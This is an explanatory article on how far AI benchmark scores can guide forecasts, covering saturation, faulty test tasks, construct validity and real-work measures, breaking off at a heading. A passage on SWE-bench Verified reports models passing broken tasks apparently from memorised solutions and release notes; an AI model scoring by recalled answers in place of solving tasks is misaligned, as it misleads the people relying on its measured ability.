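Here r is the score for guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards the lead was half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

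Much of the newer models' original lead came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge. On two further benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual procedure checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, and newer models had no lead under that procedure. When the models instead had to pick from a list of possible answers, the newer ones led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Removing the multiple-choice format from MMLU made the lead on that test disappear. The ARC and HellaSwag results also count against the explanation that newer models had memorised the test questions, because the questions were the same in both formats.

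With equal practice, the measured progress since November 2023 at a given level of compute shrank about sixfold. So when analysts use benchmark scores to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling, part of the apparent saving may come from better preparation for the test. Compute also became a better guide to performance after the practice. The equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%, and 96% of the variation in GSM8K scores, up from 90%.

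These findings are consistent with real progress. The comparison holds compute fixed, so it leaves out gains from larger training runs. It also covers only models with at most 70 billion parameters, from a period that ended before reasoning models became common. Practice can also teach a model something useful, particularly in mathematics. But forecasters should know how developers prepared a model before treating a jump in its scores as a jump in general ability.

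### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind that study, nevertheless defends competitive benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts the usual complaints about gaming and narrow goals but points out that the contests still worked. ImageNet was central to advances in image recognition in the 2010s and supported better models for nearly a decade, despite intense competition on a test set that anyone could download. Hardt has since written a book about why this worked, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026).

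The best evidence in the essay is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but differing as much as possible in other respects. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. If the records had come mostly from luck or from fitting the quirks of one test, the ranking should have changed.

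The scores themselves differed even between similar datasets, and forecasters need scores to extrapolate. Suppose the best systems of three successive years get 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 50, 65 and 70 on another. Both tests rank the systems in the same order, but the first series suggests steady progress and the second a slowdown. Hardt's evidence is a good reason to believe that a new ImageNet record marked a better method, but a forecaster can't use it to predict how much better next year's method will be or when a score will reach 90.

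Hardt acknowledges that even the rankings are less reliable for language models. Developers prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees, and many comparisons now combine scores from several tasks, so the results depend on which benchmarks are included. In some popular combined indexes, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report that benchmarks often disagree about which model is better even when they target similar skills, and recommend giving all models the same training before each test. This is practical for models with downloadable weights, but outsiders often cannot do it with closed commercial models.

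## How benchmarks saturate: a study of 60

A benchmark is of little use to forecasters once the leading models all score about the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how many of 60 text-based benchmarks for language models had reached this point. They mostly chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores on each benchmark, along with its age, size, question format and other properties.

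### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores differ by no more than chance could produce and are close to the highest that models can reach in practice. A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated.

The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, the top five were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. A better model could still score much higher on LiveBench, but it could beat the MATH-500 record by at most 0.8 points.

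Neither condition refers to human performance. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and models that have all passed the human score can still differ from one another.

### The saturation index

The researchers turned the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps, in which s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions:

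1. SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^α
2. SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
3. R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ
4. S = exp(−R²)

The first step estimates the standard error of the first and fifth models' scores, which is how much each score typically varies by chance. The second combines the two errors, the third divides the gap between the scores by the combined error, and the last converts this ratio into the index, S. S is 1 if the two models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

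The first step is the ordinary formula for sampling error, except that the exponent α is 0.5 instead of 1. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had only 100. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers chose this value to keep the largest ones from getting a low index merely because of their size.

The choice matters a great deal. Take a benchmark with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%:

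| α | Effective number of questions | SE_Δ | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.404 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 4.94 | almost 0 | Very low |

By ordinary statistics, the two models' scores differ by almost five standard errors, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with α = 0.5, the benchmark counts as highly saturated based on the same two scores.

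The paper's sensitivity check shows the same problem across the whole sample. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category. Changing it to 0 left 23.3%, and comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth left 48.3%. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. So the index is a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close their top models' scores are, but the number that count as saturated depends heavily on the settings.

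The formula also leaves out the second condition. The researchers use the top score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench therefore gets an index of 0.99, higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500, even though the best score on LiveBench is about 20 points short of perfect. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated, which they could tell only from the raw scores.

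### What the study found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those had 0.9 or above. The leading models have similar scores on these benchmarks, some of which are saturated, while progress on others has stagnated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share with a saturation index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% for benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the properties. The sample may understate the effect of age, because developers tend to stop reporting tests that every model passes, and a benchmark usually needed several recent reports to be included. The figure for the newer benchmarks is more worrying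 for forecasters, because a test less than two years old has had little time to produce a trend.

The other consistent predictor was size, as benchmarks with more questions had a lower index. This follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers S for the same gap between models. Writing larger tests is still good advice, because they can detect smaller differences.

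Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, and their abstract presents this as a main result. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for the study to detect even a large benefit. If two of the four had been saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would have run from 7% to 93%.

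The comparisons for other supposed safeguards against saturation used larger samples. The researchers found no meaningful difference between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and 31 that require free-form answers. Multilingual benchmarks appeared to last longer than English ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

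### Why a flattening curve need not mean slower progress

A score carries less information about ability as it nears either end of its range. Take an improvement that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, a gain of about 0.41 on the logit scale described earlier:

| Score before | Score after | Rise in points | Standard error on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
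| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 60% would raise a score of 98% only to about 98.7%, so the record score can seem to stall while capability improves as fast as before.

The standard error also shrinks near the ends, but more slowly than the gain. At 50%, the gain is 4.5 times the standard error and easy to detect, while at 98% the two are about equal. A benchmark would need about 6,400 questions to measure ability as precisely at 98% as a 500-question test does at 50%.

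Scores near the floor can also hide progress. Models may improve considerably on a very hard test while their scores rise only from 1% to 3%, and then appear to improve suddenly. This could explain some of the late bursts in the Vienna group's map of benchmarks.

A benchmark's curve can flatten because scores are nearing the maximum or because progress has slowed. A forecaster can't tell which from the curve alone, but can check by looking at the same models' results on a harder test, where their scores are nearer the middle of the range.

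### Faulty tasks and false ceilings

Scores can also level off well short of 100% because of mistakes in the test. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test in the AI Index chart, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. Over six months, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

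OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of the tasks it examined. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the project's programmers had fixed at the same time.

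These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already close to it. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% multiplies the odds of success by 1.4 if the ceiling is 100%, but by about 3.5 if it is 83.6%. A forecaster who assumed the higher ceiling might therefore underestimate how fast models had improved.

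Or there may have been hardly any, because models could pass some of the faulty tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the record had gained in six months. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

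The successor had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Because faulty tasks can raise a score as well as limit it, a forecaster can't correct the scores by subtracting the broken share.

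### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the best-known attempt to build a test that would last. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they created it because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the first paper on the test, describes it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind.

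Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* and competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale Labs, a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and the final public version has 2,500 questions.

The filter guaranteed low scores at the start. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. Part of the later rise was therefore likely for any new model with different weaknesses from the old ones. The filter also tended to keep questions with wrong official answers, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers had to catch these errors, and they seem to have missed many. The encyclopedia article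 *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

Scores rose quickly all the same:

| Date | Best reported score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | o1 |
| February 2026 | 48.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |

The exam's creators wrote in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. The record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, so the forecast was only slightly too early. Human experts score about 90% in their own fields. The 74.2% figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

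Whether progress on the exam has slowed depends on the highest achievable score, which is unknown. Between February and November 2026, the monthly gain in logits was about a third smaller than in the year before if that ceiling is 100%, but less than a tenth smaller if it is 85%. The series also mixes test procedures, because the model with the last score was allowed to use tools. On Scale Labs' own leaderboard, which uses a single procedure, the top score is 54.8%.

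The exam could still distinguish between models in 2026. Akhtar and colleagues had given it a saturation index of 0.22, which is low. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the first model scores 54.8% and the fifth 44.5%, which gives an index of 0.34, just inside the moderate range. Even that overstates the saturation, because α = 0.5 treats the exam's 2,500 questions as 50. The ordinary 95% margins are about two points either way, so the leader is clearly ahead of the second model, at 46.5%.

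The Center for AI Safety prepared to replace the exam anyway. In September 2026 it released an updated version of HLE-Rolling, a corrected edition with some harder questions, for use once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, replaced the original in its combined index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives models no tools on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it that month, so the new version began with much less room for improvement than the old one had.

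Artificial Analysis now routinely replaces benchmarks in its index. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the firm had removed three widely used ones, including LiveCodeBench, a programming test to which Akhtar and colleagues gave a saturation index of 0.77. In September, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because models had saturated it. Each change keeps the index useful for comparing current models but interrupts the series of scores that a forecaster would extrapolate, unless someone places the old and new tests on a common scale, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index.

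The October index also gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Private questions make it harder for a model to earn a top score from memory, as models did on SWE-bench Verified. That is a reason to use them even though Akhtar and colleagues did not find that privacy keeps the top scores apart for longer.

### Saturation as mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a well-made benchmark measures a clearly defined ability, scores bunched near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Forecasters can't extrapolate from such a benchmark, but they can use it to establish a date by which AI could do the task. The inference fails if the questions were too easy or too few to expose the models' remaining weaknesses.

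Saturation also depends on how strictly the benchmark scores success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts were grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. Most of this drop is expected, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of four successes in a row if its failures are independent. The task is nearly solved for a user who needs an occasional answer, but the models are not yet reliable enough for a company that wants to run it thousands of times a day without supervision.

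## Whether benchmarks measure what they claim: a review of 445

A benchmark can have correct answers, secret questions and top scores well below the maximum, and still measure something other than the ability it is named after. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they study qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. They call these qualities constructs. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what testers should investigate before publishing a test, and its main innovation was the term "construct validity". Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

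"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" starts from an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating more over exams. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with career aims or social class, anxiety becomes the better explanation. The case for it rests on the whole pattern of correlations, including some that should be close to zero.

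A measure can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. People first accepted the mercury thermometer because the column rose when things felt hotter. It then proved more consistent than touch, physicists explained why, and people now trust the thermometer over their hands. AI benchmarks are at an earlier stage, where people still doubt a programming test if a model does well on it and then writes poor software.

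GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems mentioned earlier, can illustrate the main kinds of evidence:

- Content validity is the degree to which the questions fairly sample what the construct covers. GSM8K's creators gave their question writers varied starting prompts, so the problems are a reasonable sample of school arithmetic. They are a poor sample of mathematical reasoning as a whole, which includes proofs.
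- Convergent validity is the degree to which scores agree with other tests of the same construct. When other researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on them, probably because the originals had leaked into training data.
- Predictive validity, introduced earlier, would require GSM8K scores to predict results elsewhere, such as how many mistakes a model makes when it checks a small firm's invoices. To find out, someone would have to test the same models on both.

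### Why no benchmark stands for general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to benchmarks that researchers had come to treat as general measures of vision or language understanding. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things you find on a wall, and a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

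Their two main cases are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that had a popular leaderboard from 2018. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They eliminated many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or too little room for improvement, and kept eight or nine. The final set had no tasks about what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and it handled negation poorly. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose.

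The data also over-represent some countries. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images were from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another group found that searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores across tasks. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more. Companies have used such averages in their marketing. In January 2021, Microsoft called its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

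They argue that adding more tasks would not solve the problem, because the collection would still be incomplete. They recommend that researchers use benchmarks only for specific, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors, building test sets that vary one feature at a time, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them because they know who the voters are and can draw people at random. Benchmark designers can't sample language understanding this way, because nobody has a list of everything it includes. They could come much closer to making such a list for a narrower target, such as fixing bugs in Python projects. Even without a list, a benchmark score may correlate closely with broader ability. Hardt's evidence that ImageNet rankings carried over to very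 different images suggests that the connection can be quite strong even when the categories are arbitrary.

### From 46,114 papers to 445

Raji and colleagues argued from a few prominent cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common the weaknesses are by reviewing papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review began with every paper from three machine-learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three language-processing conferences (2020 to 2024). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did part of the screening.

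| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers from the six conferences | 46,114 |
| Title or abstract has "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" | 2,189 |
| GPT-4o mini: the paper creates a benchmark | 938 |
| GPT-4o mini: the benchmark uses text or images | 846 |
| GPT-4o mini: the benchmark is the paper's main subject | 522 |
| Human reviewers confirm that the paper qualifies | 445 |

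The researchers checked the automatic screening against 50 papers they had sorted by hand. GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine relevant papers and wrongly let through two others. Nine papers are too few to estimate how many relevant papers the model missed overall. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports.

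Twenty-nine experts read the 445 papers and filled in a long questionnaire on each. Most papers had one main reviewer, but 46 had two, so that Bean and colleagues could measure agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which both reviewers gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the reviewers agree only as often as people who pick answers blindly. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers. But reviewers agreed much less on some of the questions that matter most:

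| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the benchmark publicly available? | 95% | 0.939 |
| Do the paper's claims fit its own definition? | 93% | 0.854 |
| Does the paper give a human baseline? | 80% | 0.610 |
| Is the definition of the construct contested? | 49% | 0.317 |
| Do the authors assess the benchmark's validity? | 54% | 0.305 |
| How closely does the task resemble real use? | 32% | 0.146 |
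| Does the paper define its construct at all? | 54% | 0.073 |

In the last row, the reviewers agreed less often than they would have by chance. According to the review, 78.2% of papers define what they measure. Two reviewers who each said yes to a random 78% of papers would agree on about 66% of them, but the real reviewers agreed on only 54%. The percentages that depend on such judgments are therefore rough, since mistakes about single papers partly cancel out in a total only if they go in both directions about equally often.

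### What the reviewers found

About half of the benchmarks that define their construct use a contested definition. Harmlessness is a typical contested construct. The main text puts the contested share at 47.8%, but the appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make it 53%.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a request in plain English. About 41% use at least some artificial tasks. In one such task, a model reads made-up conversations and answers questions about what each participant believes.

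At least 27% of the 445 benchmarks include questions that their creators chose because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with. Another 21% or so of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, so a model can lose points even when it has solved the problem.

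Only 16% of the papers report uncertainty or use a statistical test when they compare models. About half (53.4%) offer some evidence that the benchmark is valid, and 35.2% check convergent validity by comparing its results with those of similar benchmarks.

Predictive validity gets the least attention. The review counts 31.2% of papers as comparing their benchmark to a more realistic setting, but most of these qualify only because a reviewer considered the benchmark itself realistic. According to the appendix, only 23 papers, about 5%, compared scores with results from a more realistic setting. A medical benchmark would pass this check if its creators also looked at how well the same models helped doctors in practice.

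The reviewers judged the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in all but 18 cases, and they agreed with one another on this question. Exaggeration often comes later, when someone reads a score on school arithmetic as a measure of logical reasoning.

Newer benchmarks are not obviously better documented. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced the results of eight benchmark reviews by Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). One benchmark passed, three had flaws, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

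### The extrapolator's argument

Someone who extends a benchmark curve to predict an effect on the world relies on four premises:

1. Scores will keep rising as projected.
2. The score tracks the ability.
3. The ability produces the real-world effect.
4. These relations stay the same as models improve.

The scarcity of statistical tests weakens the premise about rising scores. If most papers give no margin of error, a forecaster can't tell whether a two-point gain is progress or luck, and a trend line fitted to a few such gains may be badly wrong. But poor construct validity doesn't make a trend less likely to continue, because scores can rise smoothly even on a test that doesn't measure what it claims to.

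Contested definitions, questions chosen for convenience and format requirements all make benchmark scores weaker evidence of ability. The definitions are the hardest to fix. If two forecasters mean different things by "reasoning", they can accept the same curve and still expect different things from a model that scores 95%. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger models tend to do better on all of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each question with how much it demands of each skill, the approach used in ability scales.

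Few benchmarks use real-world tasks or compare their results with realistic settings, so the link between ability and real-world performance is mostly untested. Any weakness in this link compounds weakness in the link between scores and ability. Suppose scores correlate 0.8 with an ability, and the ability correlates 0.8 with success at work. If nothing else connects scores with success, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and scores account for only 41% of the variation in success.

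A forecaster who wants to relate scores directly to effects, without establishing what ability the scores measure, needs records of both. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer need not care whether workers can arrange blocks, as long as a block test predicts something the employer does care about. But the employer needs records of past workers to know that it does. A forecaster has no such records for AI systems that don't exist yet. Cronbach and Meehl say that people who must predict behaviour in new situations have to rely on some general construct for this reason.

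The premise that the relations stay the same has the least evidence for or against it, because the review looked at each benchmark only once. One reason to doubt it is that developers may prepare more and more for a popular benchmark, in which case a point gained late could mean less than a point gained early.

Stronger models also make different kinds of mistakes. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a 91-task test in which weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable output. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Users will notice an unusable file at once but may never notice a missing detail, so harm may not fall in proportion to the number of mistakes.

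### Paid freelance work

One way to test whether benchmark scores predict real-world effects is to give AI systems work that people have paid for. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one project, the client wants a new version of an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's.

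The best of six agents scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* reports that it earned $1,810 out of a possible $143,991. That is only 1.3% of the value, which suggests that the successes were mostly on cheaper projects.

| Date | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | best of six agents |
| About six months later | under 5% | – |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | Claude Fable 5 |
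| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The July figure comes from Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and the November figure from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. The figure for the first six months appears in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, an article for personnel managers that cited it as evidence that little had changed.

Extrapolating from those six months would have badly underestimated later progress. Even if the record had reached 5% by then, extending the trend on the logit scale gives about 10% for November 2026, a quarter of the actual result. So a measure can consist entirely of real work and still be hard to project, in this case because its early scores were close to the floor, where large improvements barely change the score.

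The jump also suggests why the relation between benchmark scores and finished work may not stay constant. One bad step can make a whole project fail. If a project has 20 steps that must all be right, and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 83% of the time will complete 2.4% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete 44%. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement is a gain of 13 percentage points, which an observer might well describe as a slowdown near the maximum score.

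The index also has validity problems if it is meant to represent employment in general. Freelance projects come with a written brief and end with a product that someone can inspect. Much of the work inside companies has neither, and workers there are expected to know things that nobody wrote down.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI's trial of AI models on its own work more closely resembles an ordinary job. It grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, for which one researcher tried to get AI agents to do three difficult tasks, mostly from his own work. The agents failed at all three. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt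 at each task, without help.

The models were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Hong and colleagues recount that Fable 5.1, even when given many examples of Epoch AI's style, designed a graphic with far too much information in it. They think benchmarks overstate progress at real work partly because benchmark creators favour tasks that are easy to grade. If AI is also strongest at those tasks, the selection alone would make scores overstate how useful AI is.

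Hong found that in the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. But the two are nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so a forecaster who knew only the index would have expected them to do about equally well. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

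Part of the gap could be luck, because the trial is small. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A true gap of zero would be unlikely, but a true gap of 5 or 30 points would not be very surprising.

A single number can also hide how much two models differ at particular jobs. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

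Another measure of professional work gives a different ranking from Epoch AI's. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test, although they consider it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields where its creators expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Both rankings may be right about the work they cover, but two tests of "real work" that disagree about the best model fail a basic check of convergent validity. Tests need this check even when their tasks are realistic.

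### Ranking with imperfect measures

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a measure doesn't have to be perfect to put models in roughly the right order. For example, an audit corrected errors in 42% of the main problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. Scores rose as a result, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

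Even the capabilities index matches results on the Remote Labor Index better than it matched those in Epoch AI's trial. Mantell and Stewart list Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first place in October 2026, with 169 points each. According to Anthropic's figures, both complete about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A single pair of models is weak evidence, whether or not their results match.

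A second reply is that measures of real work are rising too, and this reply has become much stronger since 2025. Agents then completed one freelance project in forty, and a year later the best agent completed two in five, the largest change in the series. In 2025, a sceptic could have concluded that benchmark gains were mostly hollow, because agents nearly matched human scores on SWE-bench Verified but completed so few freelance projects. Those gains correctly indicated the direction of change, and anyone who dismissed them because of the benchmarks' poor validity would have missed the rise that followed.

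Neither reply tells a forecaster how to turn a benchmark score into a date. To predict the share of freelance projects that AI will complete in 2028, a forecaster needs to know how that share changes with benchmark scores, which requires results on both for many of the same models. The public record of the Remote Labor Index covers little more than a year, and most of the rise came in the last few months. Until there is more data, the safest use of a benchmark is to predict results on tasks much like its own. Forecasts about paid work should have wide margins on both sides, since sceptics in 2025 expected too little progress.

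## Ability scales: ADeLe and the OECD indicators

A benchmark score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the system, just as a high jumper's success rate depends on the height of the bar as well as on the jumper. In 2017, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo distinguished between task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a set of tasks, and ability-oriented evaluation, which uses such results to estimate the system's underlying abilities. An ability estimate is meant to work like the height that a jumper clears half the time, which describes the jumper and can be used to predict how they would do at any other height.

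Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* study that evaluates 15 language models in this way. In its supplement, Zhou and colleagues argue that task-oriented testing was good enough when each AI system had one job, but cannot cover everything people ask a general-purpose model to do. Real problems may also be harder or easier than benchmark questions from the same field.

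### Abilities as a link between benchmarks and jobs

Tolan and colleagues (2021) made early use of the idea in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*. They wanted to estimate which occupations AI could affect, but few benchmarks resemble anything people do at work, so they used 14 broad abilities to connect benchmarks to occupations. According to Zhou and colleagues, Tolan's team took generic work tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases, and recorded which of the 14 abilities each task and each benchmark required. A benchmark is then relevant to every job that needs the same abilities, including jobs for which nobody has built an AI system.

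Tolan and colleagues used research activity on the benchmarks as a proxy for AI's potential to affect work that needs those abilities. Activity is easier to compare across benchmarks than scores, which have no common unit. But it measures effort, and researchers can work on a problem for years without solving it. The yes-or-no ratings also don't show how much of an ability is needed. A cashier who counts out change and an actuary who prices pensions both need quantitative reasoning, but the actuary needs much more of it.

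### What a demand level means

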